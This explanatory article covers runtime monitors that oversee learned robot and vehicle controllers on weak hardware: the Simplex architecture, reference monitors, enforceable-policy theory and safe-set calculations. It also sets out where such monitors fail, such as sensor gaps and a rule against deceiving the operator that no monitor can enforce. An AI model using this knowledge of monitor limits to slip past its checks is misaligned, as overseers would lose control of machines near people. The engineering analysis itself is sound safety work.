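# Safety checks for AI-controlled machines on hardware too weak to run a model

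## What is a safety check that is simpler than the system it checks?

A runtime safety check is a small device or program that sits between the software steering a machine and the machine's moving parts. It compares what the machine is doing, or is about to do, with a fixed rule, and overrides the software when the machine is about to break that rule. Engineers used such checks long before neural networks controlled machines. The checks matter more now because aircraft, cars, robots and industrial plants increasingly run on learned controllers, and nobody can yet prove that a large learned controller is safe. The check often runs on a chip that can neither store nor run the controller's program.

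In a warehouse robot that picks goods out of bins, the *controller*, the software that decides what the machine does next, can be a vision-language-action model. This is a neural network that runs on a graphics processor, takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. Fortune (2026) reported that Nomagic, a robotics company, has such a model working on the robots of paying customers. The model sends commands to the *actuators*, here the motors in the arm and the wheels. The power for those motors passes through a second, far smaller computer with a few sensors of its own, perhaps for joint speeds and for people who come close. This computer runs the *monitor*, a program that compares the sensor readings with fixed limits. When the arm nears a limit, the small computer cuts the model off from the motors, and a *backup controller*, a short, plain program, brings the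 arm to rest and holds it there.

Agility Robotics arrived at this layout by trial and error with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over whenever communication with it failed. So the company moved the check on board, into a safety programmable logic controller (PLC), a dedicated industrial computer that steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Digit also gained a "Category 1" stop, which, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, keeps the actuators powered while the machine slows down and cuts their power only afterwards. A biped needs this because it falls if its power is cut at once. Agility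 still keeps the Digits it has deployed behind physical barriers.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard form of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha. An untrusted, high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, a simple trusted controller stands by, and trusted logic switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to engineers' need to try out new, complicated controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment kept running.

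Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a team has a slow sorter it has proved correct and a fast, complicated one it cannot prove correct. It can still use the fast one. A small verified object holds the list and lets the fast sorter move items but not change, add or delete them. When the fast sorter finishes, the object goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. If they are not, or if a timer runs out first, the slow sorter sorts the list. A faulty fast sorter can therefore waste time, but the output will still be correct. Sha points out that this would hold even if a human did the fast sorting.

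A machine's commands are harder to check than a list, because there is usually no quick way to tell whether a steering command, for example, is the right one. Sha instead proposes checking the weaker condition that the backup could still recover the machine after it carried out the command. Commands that fail this check never reach the actuators, and all others are allowed through, even though they may not be right. The states from which the backup can recover are called the *safe set*, and working out which states belong to it is the hard part of any real design. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight-control software was new and elaborate, while its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller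 can handle.

The untrusted part can be as complicated as the designer wants, as long as the switch and the backup can be trusted. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another.

Simplex belongs to a wider family, *runtime assurance*, which keeps a system safe during operation instead of proving the main controller safe beforehand. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define the mechanism as a function. It takes the machine's state $x$ and the command $u_{\text{des}}$ that the main controller desires, and it returns the command $u_{\text{act}}$ that the actuators receive:

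$$(x,\; u_{\text{des}}) \;\mapsto\; u_{\text{act}}$$

The function must keep the state within the safety constraints and, subject to that, keep $u_{\text{act}}$ as close to $u_{\text{des}}$ as it can. A Simplex switch does this crudely, by either passing the command through unchanged or replacing it with the backup's. Other members of the family change the command only as much as safety requires.

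The definition does not depend on how the main controller computes $u_{\text{des}}$. As Hobbs and colleagues observe, the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A robot maker can retrain its model, or replace it with one a hundred times larger, and keep the same proof about the small part. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified, so the practical course is to limit the controller's authority.

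A simple safety check guarantees safety and very little else. If the fast sorter always fails, the list is still sorted, but at the speed of the slow one. If a robot's AI model keeps driving it towards its limits, the monitor keeps stopping it, and the robot stays safe but does no work. The guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of how the machine moves, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real machine moves too differently from that model. They add that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system whose main controller already deserves some. Runtime assurance is not a substitute for testing that controller.

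### What has to be trusted

The simple part counts as "trusted" only if somebody has verified three properties that Sha lists: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it still works correctly under every fault the designers assumed possible.

Computer security arrived at a similar list much earlier, from a different worry. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and a malicious user on such a machine could write programs to attack it from within. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that a single mechanism should check every reference that a program makes to data, to devices or to other programs. This is the *reference monitor*, and Anderson set three requirements for it:

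- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If it is ever switched off for the sake of some program, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

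Anderson then applied the list to a commercial system, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that confinement whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, for instance to read a file, so the check was not always invoked. The whole operating system did not qualify as the check either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and teams that tried to break into it had succeeded.

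For the warehouse robot, these requirements mean that the model must have no way to rewrite the monitor's program. If the two share a processor, a separation kernel has preventing this as one of its jobs. The only wire to the motors must run through the monitor, and the monitor's code must be short.

The second requirement also gives a way to draw the boundary of the *trusted computing base*, the set of all hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The guarantee does not depend on anything outside the base, including the robot's model. The base includes the monitor, the backup controller, the chip they run on, the sensors they read, the switch that cuts the power, and the tools that turned the source code into machine code, unless somebody checks the tools' output separately. People tend to forget the sensors and the tools. Anderson, too, assumed that the hardware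 worked and left physical protection to other measures.

The two traditions differ in a way that matters for learned controllers. Sha's conditions guard against accidental faults, while Anderson's guard against someone deliberately looking for a gap in the check.

### How weak the hardware is

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, needs 14 GB for its parameters alone. Seven billion is an ordinary size for a robot model. The models that *H-VLA* (2026) compares have between 3.3 and 7.7 billion parameters.

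By comparison, Texas Instruments' *TMS570LC4357-SEP*, the space-grade version of a microcontroller for safety-critical control, has 4 MB of program memory, 512 KB of working memory and a clock of up to 300 MHz. Texas Instruments gives the same figures for the standard version. Storing the 14 GB would take 3,500 of these chips. The chip is also too slow to run the model. One pass through 7 billion parameters takes at least one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 14 billion operations, and the chip manages about 500 million simple instructions a second. Even with unlimited memory, it would need about 28 seconds to produce a single output.

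Infineon's *AURIX™ 32-bit TC4Dx A-step COM* (2025), the data sheet for a larger automotive safety chip, lists 20 MB of program memory, about 10.8 MB of working memory and a clock speed of 500 MHz. The model is still 700 times too large for this chip.

Robot models are getting both larger and smaller. *ScaleVLA* (2026) reaches 552 billion parameters and needs four data-centre graphics processors. *TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the large language model that usually sits in the middle, leaving only 0.2 billion parameters. The table compares these models with the 4 MB chip, assuming 2 bytes per parameter except for TurboVLA, whose memory use was measured.

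| Robot model | Parameters | Memory | Multiple of 4 MB | Time per batch of movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboVLA (Xie and colleagues) | 0.2 billion | 0.9 GiB | about 240 | 31 ms, one desktop graphics card |
| π0 (in *H-VLA*) | 3.3 billion | 6.6 GB | 1,650 | 73 ms, same type of card |
| *H-VLA* | 7.7 billion | 15.4 GB | 3,850 | 103 ms, same type of card |
| *ScaleVLA* | 552 billion | 1,104 GB | 276,000 | 384 ms, four data-centre processors |

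### Why it stays weak

Several things keep the safety controller less powerful than the main computer, even though chips get cheaper every year. The most obvious is cost. Every robot or car carries the check, and on most of them it will hardly ever intervene, so a manufacturer has little reason to pay for a second graphics processor to run it.

Heat is another constraint. A desktop graphics card draws hundreds of watts and needs fans. A safety chip may sit next to an engine or inside a sealed joint, and Infineon rates some versions of its chip for ambient temperatures from −40 to +125 °C.

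A check that comes late is worthless, so the longest time it can take matters most. Nesti and colleagues point out that graphics processors and the software for running neural networks are designed for good average speed, and that their delays vary widely, especially when several networks use the same memory and data paths at once. An arm moving at one metre per second covers 38 centimetres in the 384 milliseconds that *ScaleVLA* typically takes. In 10 milliseconds, the arm moves one centimetre and a 300 MHz chip goes through 3 million clock cycles, which is plenty for comparing a few dozen readings with their limits. On a simple processor, an engineer can also put a firm bound on how long that comparison takes.

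A check that runs for years also has to survive random faults, such as a bit in memory flipped by radiation or electrical noise. The Texas Instruments chip has two processor cores in lockstep, which means that both execute the same instructions and circuitry compares the results. Its memory corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects two. The chip can also test its own cores and memory, and it signals errors to outside hardware through a dedicated pin. These features take up chip area that could have been used to make the chip faster, and the overhead grows with the size of the chip. Lockstep does not catch mistakes in the program, because both cores execute the same mistake and their results still match.

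The last obstacle is the cost of certification, and it probably matters most. Sha mentions an aircraft whose autopilot meets Level A, the strictest level of the avionics software standard DO-178B. The flight guidance system that sends the autopilot its commands meets only Level C, because it is too complex to meet a stricter one. NVIDIA, which is extending its safety platform from cars to robots, reports over 18,000 engineering years invested in vehicle safety and over 7 million lines of safety-assessed code. That comes to roughly 400 lines per engineer per year. Those years also included chip design and other work, so the figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but it shows why developers are careful about adding code to a safety program.

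Memory is therefore often not what limits the check. At 4 bytes per instruction, 4 MB holds about a million instructions, three to five times as many as in the operating system that Anderson thought too large to analyse. Even if a safety chip had a hundred times the memory, somebody would still have to vouch for whatever goes into it.

### Why a smaller neural network does not help

A network with a million parameters takes up 2 MB and would fit. Why not train one to recognise dangerous movements and use it as the monitor?

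The first difficulty with such a network is specifying what it should do. Suppose a robot arm must not exceed a quarter of a metre per second while a person is within one metre. A programmer can write that rule as two comparisons, which a reviewer can read. A network that has learned "dangerous movement" from examples has no written rule to review, and a test score is not a substitute. TurboVLA succeeds at 97.6% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of robot exercises. That is excellent for a model of its size, but a certifier can't use it to determine what will happen in the next untested situation. Hobbs and colleagues note that civil aviation calls an event "extremely improbable" only if it is expected about once in a billion flight hours.

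Researchers have proved properties of some neural controllers, and this is easier for small networks. But a proof needs a precisely stated property. Once someone has written that property down, the chip can usually evaluate it directly, and a network only enlarges the trusted computing base. An exception is a property that is clear but takes too long to compute, such as the boundary of the safe set for a complicated machine. Nesti and colleagues mention networks that estimate such boundaries, but they advise certifying any such network before using it in a monitor, which raises the problem of proof again.

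A small network trained to imitate the large one is also likely to inherit the large one's blind spots. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues more generally that copies and variants of a learned component tend to share design faults and so fail together, and that a backup should therefore work in a completely different way.

### What a check can look at

A monitor can read the machine's state, such as its position, speed, temperature and distance to the nearest person. It can also read the command before it reaches the actuators, or the activations of the controller's neural network as it computes. Nesti and colleagues allow for all three in their design, but for the rover in their experiments they used a safety envelope, with limits on things like speed and the distance to nearby obstacles. They left methods that analyse the network's behaviour to future work.

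Small checks nearly always use only the machine's state and the command. Twenty 4-byte readings take up 80 bytes, which any microcontroller can process thousands of times a second, while the model's internals take up gigabytes. Retraining changes those internals, so a check that relied on them would have to be verified again each time, losing the main benefit of the Simplex approach. Speeds and distances also have fixed physical meanings, whereas nobody can yet say as precisely what a given pattern of activations means.

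A simpler check catches fewer kinds of fault. A monitor that measures only speeds and positions will not stop a robot from putting the wrong goods in every parcel if the robot's movements stay within the set limits.

The check is also only as good as its sensors, and in the newest designs even a simple check can depend on a learned model to interpret them. Agility plans to let the next Digit work near people without barriers, using AI on an NVIDIA computer to detect them. NVIDIA gives the example of an autonomous forklift that loads trailers, where site cameras and a learned model track people. A finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a short list of conditions and moves between them by fixed rules, controls when the forklift stops or slows. It runs on an isolated part of the chip. The same state machine also switches off the forklift's onboard safety system while the forklift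 is inside a trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area. Another monitor turns the protection back on if it detects blocked cameras or unfamiliar conditions. If the learned model misses a worker in good light, the state machine will follow its rules and leave the protection off, so the model is now part of the trusted computing base.

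## What rules can a device with a few kilobytes of memory enforce?

Most rules that engineers want to impose on a machine take very little memory to enforce, often only a few bits. When a small device cannot enforce a rule, the reason is usually the rule's logical form or the lack of a sensor for something the rule mentions.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists describe a run of a machine as a sequence of states or events, and a rule as the set of runs it permits. A *safety property* is a rule that something bad never happens, such as a robot arm exceeding its speed limit. A *liveness property* is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as a parcel arriving.

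Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. A rule $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. With $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ steps of the run and $\beta$ for a continuation:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Once the arm has gone too fast, nothing it does later can change that, so the violation shows in a finite record. A rule is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ can still turn out well:

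$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

A parcel that has not arrived after a year might still arrive tomorrow, so no finite record ever proves this rule broken.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every rule combines a safety property and a liveness property. "Deliver the parcel without hitting anyone" splits into "never hit anyone" and "eventually deliver the parcel". An engineer can make this split before deciding what the monitor should enforce.

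### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Fifteen years later, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. The monitor has access only to the current run, so the rule must judge each run by itself. If a history breaks the rule, the monitor must halt the program there, even if a later step would have fixed the violation, because the program might never take that step. The monitor must also reject a bad run after a finite time. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

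Some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the program. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this exception into a general test. They separate controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, from events it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a failure. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes unavoidable at an event that the monitor could have prevented. They compare two rules:

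- After a failure, nobody may log in for three ticks of the clock. A monitor can enforce this, because it can refuse the login.
- A delivery must follow each request within three ticks. A monitor cannot enforce this. After a request and three ticks the run still complies, so the monitor has to let it go on. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and no monitor can refuse a tick.

A monitor can observe, but not block, much of what matters in a physical machine. It can block a command to a motor, but it can't instantly change the speed an arm already has. It can still enforce a speed limit, because the arm normally exceeds the limit only after some command has made that unavoidable, and the monitor can block that command. It therefore has to act before the arm reaches the limit.

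### The beam and the shield

Schneider describes these monitors as *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states, one of which is current, and a list of transitions, each made up of a starting state, an event and a resulting state. If the current state has a transition for the next event, the monitor allows the event and updates the current state. Otherwise, the monitor intervenes.

Some radiation therapy machines have several modes. One of them, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. On such a machine, the beam may fire only if, since the last change of mode, a sensor has confirmed that the shield is in place. A device needs only two states to enforce this rule, "confirmed" and "unconfirmed", and it starts in "unconfirmed".

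| Current state | Mode changes | Sensor confirms shield | Controller orders beam to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | stay in unconfirmed | go to confirmed | no transition: the monitor blocks the beam |
| Confirmed | go to unconfirmed | stay in confirmed | the beam fires; stay in confirmed |

Two states take one bit of memory. Let $b$ be 1 in the confirmed state, and let $m$ and $c$ be 1 at the moments when the mode changes and when the sensor confirms the shield. The new value of the bit is

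$$b' = (b \lor c) \land \lnot m$$

and the beam may fire only while $b = 1$. If a confirmation and a mode change arrive at the same instant, the formula sets the bit to 0, which is the cautious choice. A few logic gates and a single storage cell can do all of this without a processor.

One bit is enough because the histories that comply with the rule, however long, fall into two groups: those after which the beam may fire at once and those after which it may not. The same method works for any safety property. Two histories belong in the same group if exactly the same continuations are permitted after both. A rule with $n$ groups needs $n$ states, or $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ bits, and no design can use fewer. If the confirmation should also expire after a minute, for example, the monitor must count up to 60,000 milliseconds, which takes 16 bits.

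### What a monitor gains by changing commands

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker let the monitor also suppress a step or insert one of its own. They called the result an *edit automaton* and proved that it can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

An edit automaton can enforce some rules by holding steps back. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper about software agents, uses the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. No finite history permanently breaks this rule, because the confirmation could still arrive. An edit automaton can enforce it by storing each payment and releasing it only when the confirmation arrives. This method works for what Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call renewal properties, where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to acceptable finite histories. *What Can Be Enforced?* also proves that a monitor cannot enforce the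 rule if it must allow or refuse each payment immediately and cannot take it back. The confirmation may never come for a payment it allows, and refusing the payment also blocks the runs in which the confirmation would have come.

Most machines are in that second position. A steering command that arrives ten seconds late is useless, and a drilled hole can't be undone, so holding commands back does little to help a machine's monitor.

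A monitor can enforce many more rules if it can insert commands. For example, a pacemaker must send a pulse if the heart has not beaten for a certain time. Enforcing this deadline requires a circuit that can send the pulse itself. A monitor that can only halt the pacemaker cannot do this, and halting would be a terrible response anyway. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) proposes enforcement hardware built for the individual patient, which guarantees a safe minimum of service even during an attack. The designers checked it with a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviour for violations.

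Sha's sorting program also delivers a sorted list because its trusted part can sort. In general, a monitor can guarantee a good outcome only if the trusted part can produce that outcome without help. For a delivery robot, such a guarantee would require a trusted backup that can find its way through a city. If anyone could verify that backup, there would be much less need for the untrusted controller.

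A monitor can halt a program or replace the forbidden step with an acceptable one. Schneider thought the choice made no material difference, which is reasonable if the question is which rules a monitor can enforce. The choice matters a great deal for a two-legged robot like Digit, which has to stay upright while it stops. But finding a good replacement can take more computing than detecting the violation. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a monitor for adaptive cruise control, where a car keeps its distance from the one ahead. The monitor can suppress, delay or insert events at any moment. To find a safe correction, it calculates during the drive which states the car could reach. The overhead in the experiments was small, but the calculation still takes far more arithmetic than updating one bit.

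### What fits in constant memory

A device can enforce a speed limit by storing only the limit, with no history. To enforce "No start without a position fix in the last second", it needs a counter of the milliseconds since the last fix. The counter can stop at 1,001 because the rule treats all fixes more than a second old the same, so 10 bits are enough.

A small device can also enforce many rules at once. Schneider points out that running several halting monitors in a row enforces all their rules. A hundred rules with a 16-bit counter each take 200 bytes, a twentieth of a 4 KB memory. Monitors that replace commands are harder to combine. One may switch a command to braking while another blocks braking because a lorry is close behind.

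No fixed amount of memory is enough to enforce a rule that must distinguish between an unlimited number of histories. Schneider's example is the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, since that sum can grow forever. In a warehouse, "never load the same parcel twice" has the same problem, because every parcel loaded so far affects what the robot may do next. If each serial number takes 8 bytes, 4 KB can hold only 512 of them. A cap on a total, such as "never give this patient more than 1,000 units of radiation", can be enforced with fixed memory because the counter only needs to go up to 1,000.

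An engineer can often replace a rule that does not fit in memory with a stricter one that does. Suppose a robot must not load the same parcel twice. The monitor can let it load a parcel only if the serial number is higher than the last one loaded. This takes 8 bytes and prevents repeats, but the robot also turns away every parcel that arrives out of order. Basin and colleagues call a monitor *sound* if it prevents every run that breaks the rule, and *transparent* if it never stops a run that complies. With the stricter rule, the monitor is still sound for the original rule but no longer transparent. The strictest possible rule would prevent the machine from ever starting.

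Schneider expected that finite memory would not be a limitation in practice, because the policies real systems enforce need only modest storage. He seems to be right about rules that guard against physical danger. Limits on speed, distance, temperature and time all fit in a few kilobytes, and Copilot, a language for writing flight monitors, produces only monitors that run in constant memory. The rules that need a lot of memory tend to be about bookkeeping, like the one about parcels.

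The rules a monitor can enforce also depend on which part of the history it stores. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies *shallow-history automata*, which record which kinds of event have happened but not their order. With $n$ kinds of event, this takes $n$ bits. That is enough to enforce a rule like "once a tank has held a toxic chemical, never fill it with food", but not the rule for the radiation beam, which depends on order. The beam may fire after "mode changed, then shield confirmed" but not after "shield confirmed, then mode changed", and both sequences leave the same set of events in memory. A shallow-history monitor therefore cannot enforce this rule even with three bits, one for each kind of event, while the automaton above enforces it with one bit.

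Fong also describes a variant that can erase events from the set. If each mode change erases the earlier confirmation, the monitor can again enforce the beam rule. But Fong proved that there are some safety properties the monitor cannot enforce, whatever it erases, because a finite number of event kinds gives only a finite number of sets.

Talhi and colleagues later limited the length of the stored history directly with *bounded-history automata*, which keep at most a fixed number of past events. One event is enough for the beam, the last mode change or the last confirmation, whichever came later. They applied the same limit to edit automata, where it matters even more because held-back steps also take up memory.

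### Sorting everyday demands

The table sorts some common demands, assuming a monitor that can block or replace commands but cannot do the machine's job itself.

| Demand | Can the monitor enforce it? | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below a speed limit | Yes, if it blocks commands early enough | only the limit |
| No start without a position fix in the last second | Yes, by refusing the start | 10 bits |
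| Get a new position fix every second | No, it can only react when one is missing | 10 bits to detect |
| Finish the delivery | No, no finite history breaks this rule | none would help |
| Finish the delivery within an hour | No, it can only report the failure | 12 bits to detect, counting seconds |
| Do not deceive the operator | No | none would help |

The second and third demands use the same sensor and counter. The only difference is that the monitor can refuse a start command but can't guarantee a position fix, which depends on satellites and radio reception. An engineer who wants the third demand has to rewrite it as something the monitor can do, such as "if the last fix is more than a second old, hand over to the backup controller".

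A monitor cannot enforce the demand about deception. Whether a message deceives depends on what the operator believes and what the controller's internal data mean, and the monitor can measure neither. Schneider also excludes rules about the flow of information from those a monitor can enforce, because whether a signal carries information depends on what it would have been in other runs. For example, a status light wired to stay green is correct in every run in which nothing goes wrong, but the record of such a run doesn't show that the light would also have been green if something had. A monitor can enforce a narrower rule, such as requiring the displayed speed to be within 5% of the measured speed. This prevents one false statement that the designers thought of, but it doesn't prevent the operator from being misled in other ways.

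### Rules whose terms have no sensor

A logically correct rule still fails if its terms do not match the monitor's inputs. In the beam rule, "fire" must cover every way power can reach the beam, including any maintenance mode. "Shield confirmed" must come from a switch that the shield presses. If it comes from the software's order to move the shield, the monitor will let the beam fire even when the shield is stuck.

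Some rules depend on things that no sensor measures. "Do not start while a person is inside the fence" is a safety property, needs no memory and ends in a command that the monitor can refuse, but a microcontroller has no input that measures whether a person is there. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this as a general problem. Safety requirements are about objects and how they relate in space and time, while cameras produce pixels, and in open surroundings the link between the two is often incomplete.

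Factories often use a light curtain instead, a row of light beams across the entrance. The rule is then "do not start while something interrupts a beam". A box left in the entrance needlessly keeps the machine from starting. More seriously, the machine can start with a person inside, because someone who has already walked through no longer interrupts a beam. The one-bit automaton from the radiation machine helps by allowing a start only if somebody has pressed a reset button outside the fence since the last interruption. The monitor cannot check that whoever pressed the button looked inside first.

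## How does the monitor know when it must step in?

The monitor must check many times a second whether the machine is still in the safe set, the states from which the backup controller can recover it. Waiting until the machine crosses a limit would be too late, because a moving machine cannot stop instantly.

### Stopping distance

Take a vehicle heading for a wall at speed $v$. The monitor needs a time $\tau$ to read its sensors, decide and apply the brakes, and the vehicle covers $v\tau$ in that time. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate $b$. It stops after $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers another $v^2/(2b)$. It can stop in time only if its distance $d$ from the wall satisfies

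$$d \;\ge\; v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s, with a delay of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 60 metres to stop, 10 during the delay and 50 while braking. At 40 m/s it needs 20 + 200 = 220 metres.

The delay matters most for slow machines. A robot arm that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 10 centimetres once the brakes act, so a half-second delay would account for 50 of the 60 centimetres it needs to stop.

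Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not broken any rule yet, but even if it braked hard, at 8 m/s², it would need about 125 metres to stop.

### The distance between two cars

A car ahead is different from a wall because it also needs some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turns this into a minimum following distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rule assumes the worst case that it considers reasonable. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates for its whole response time and then brakes only gently:

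$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

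Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the response time is 0.5 s. The rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / 8 ≈ 55.1 m to stop.
- The front car stops within 20² / 16 = 25 m.

The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. A microcontroller can compute it with only about a dozen arithmetic operations.

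### Limits and safe sets

Let $A$ be the set of *allowed* states, those in which the machine is currently within its limits. The safe set $S$ is a smaller set inside $A$. The car two feet from the wall is in $A$ but not in $S$.

What makes $S$ safe is *invariance*. A set is invariant under a controller if the machine, once inside the set, never leaves it while that controller is in charge:

$$x(t_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

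For the vehicle and the wall, ignoring the delay, $S$ contains the states with $d \ge v^2/(2b)$. Under full braking, both sides shrink at $v$ metres per second, the left because the vehicle is approaching the wall and the right because its speed is falling at the rate $b$. If the inequality holds when braking starts, it therefore holds until the vehicle stops.

The monitor can now apply Sha's check to each command. It predicts the state the command would lead to by the next check and applies the backup if that state is outside $S$. Suppose a cart moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², is 1.25 m from a wall and gets a new command every 0.1 s.

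| Command | Next speed | Next distance | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 2.0 m/s | 1.05 m | 1.00 m | allowed |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 2.1 m/s | 1.045 m | 1.10 m | replaced by braking |

Whichever command goes through, the cart is still in $S$ at the next check. The monitor allows a command only if it leads to a state in $S$, and the backup keeps the cart in $S$ because $S$ is invariant under it. The same argument applies to every later command, however bad the controller is.

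*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of radio networks, describes confusing the two sets as a common error. A monitor that waits until the machine has left $S$ always intervenes too late, even if the machine is still within its limits. The paper also requires the backup to have more power over the machine than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it could not undo what the controller did.

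Timing matters in the same way for monitors of learned robot controllers. *RESCUE* (2026), which tested four families of monitor on two vision-language-action models in simulation, counts an alarm as useful only if it comes while an effective intervention is still available. *RESCUE* also stresses that whether a state is recoverable depends on the available recovery manoeuvre and the time left, so a better backup makes the safe set larger.

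### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

The safe set has a formula for a cart, but usually nobody can write one down for an aircraft that can roll, pitch and stall. However, a monitor only needs to check whether one particular state is in the set, and it can do that by simulating what the backup would do from there.

The simulated manoeuvre has to meet two conditions. It must not cross any limit on the way, and it must end in a small set $B$ that engineers already know to be safe. Let $\varphi_b(t;x)$ be the state that the machine reaches if it starts in state $x$ and follows the backup for $t$ seconds. For a manoeuvre of length $T$, the state $x$ is safe if

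$$\varphi_b(t;x) \in A \;\text{ for all } t \in [0,T] \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_b(T;x) \in B$$

The second condition is necessary because a simulation has to end at some point. An aircraft in a dive can stay above its minimum altitude throughout a three-second simulation and hit the ground within the next second. $B$ has to be invariant under the backup so that the machine can stay in it indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues list typical choices of $B$: a car can stand still, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

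Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, combine the two conditions into one number, the smallest margin along the manoeuvre and at its end. The state is safe if this number is zero or positive. Their system, flown on a modified F-16, uses the number to shift control gradually from the pilot to the backup.

This test does not depend on where the manoeuvre came from, so even an untrusted program can propose one, as in the Black-Box Simplex design.

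The first condition covers every limit, including those unrelated to the original danger. Draining an overfull tank, for instance, can flood the next one. *RISK* (2026) audits the recovery procedures of industrial control systems for such problems. It classes a recovery as infeasible if the plant violates the limit the procedure is meant to restore or if time runs out, and as unsafe if the procedure makes the plant violate a different limit.

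The length $T$ also matters, because a backup with no recovery deadline may need a very long simulation. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing backup designs for lacking such a deadline and working only in a small region. Its backups recover within a guaranteed time and keep the machine safe over as large a region as possible.

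A computer can check the simulated path only at separate points. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s moves 20 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulation with that step could miss a radio mast between two points. Engineers can use shorter steps, which take more computing, or add a margin around each obstacle.

### What the methods cost on a small chip

The monitor can use a formula, look up the answer in stored data, or run a simulation. Its designers therefore have to choose whether to do the work beforehand on a large computer or during operation on a small one.

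The simplest stored data is a table. Engineers divide the range of each variable into 50 steps and compute whether the machine could recover from each combination. An aircraft model with three variables has 50³ = 125,000 combinations, which take about 16 KB at one bit each. A model with eight variables has 50⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹³ combinations, which take 4.9 terabytes and would fill more than a million of the 4 MB chips from Texas Instruments. Faster memory or cheaper chips hardly help, because each additional variable multiplies the size by 50.

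Engineers can save a lot of memory by approximating the safe set with an ellipsoid, a rounded region inside the set that the machine cannot leave while the backup is in control. They store only the numbers that describe its shape. The ellipsoid can be hard to find, but it is easy to check. Such a simple shape rarely fits the true safe set well, and the monitor intervenes unnecessarily whenever the machine is in a safe state outside the ellipsoid.

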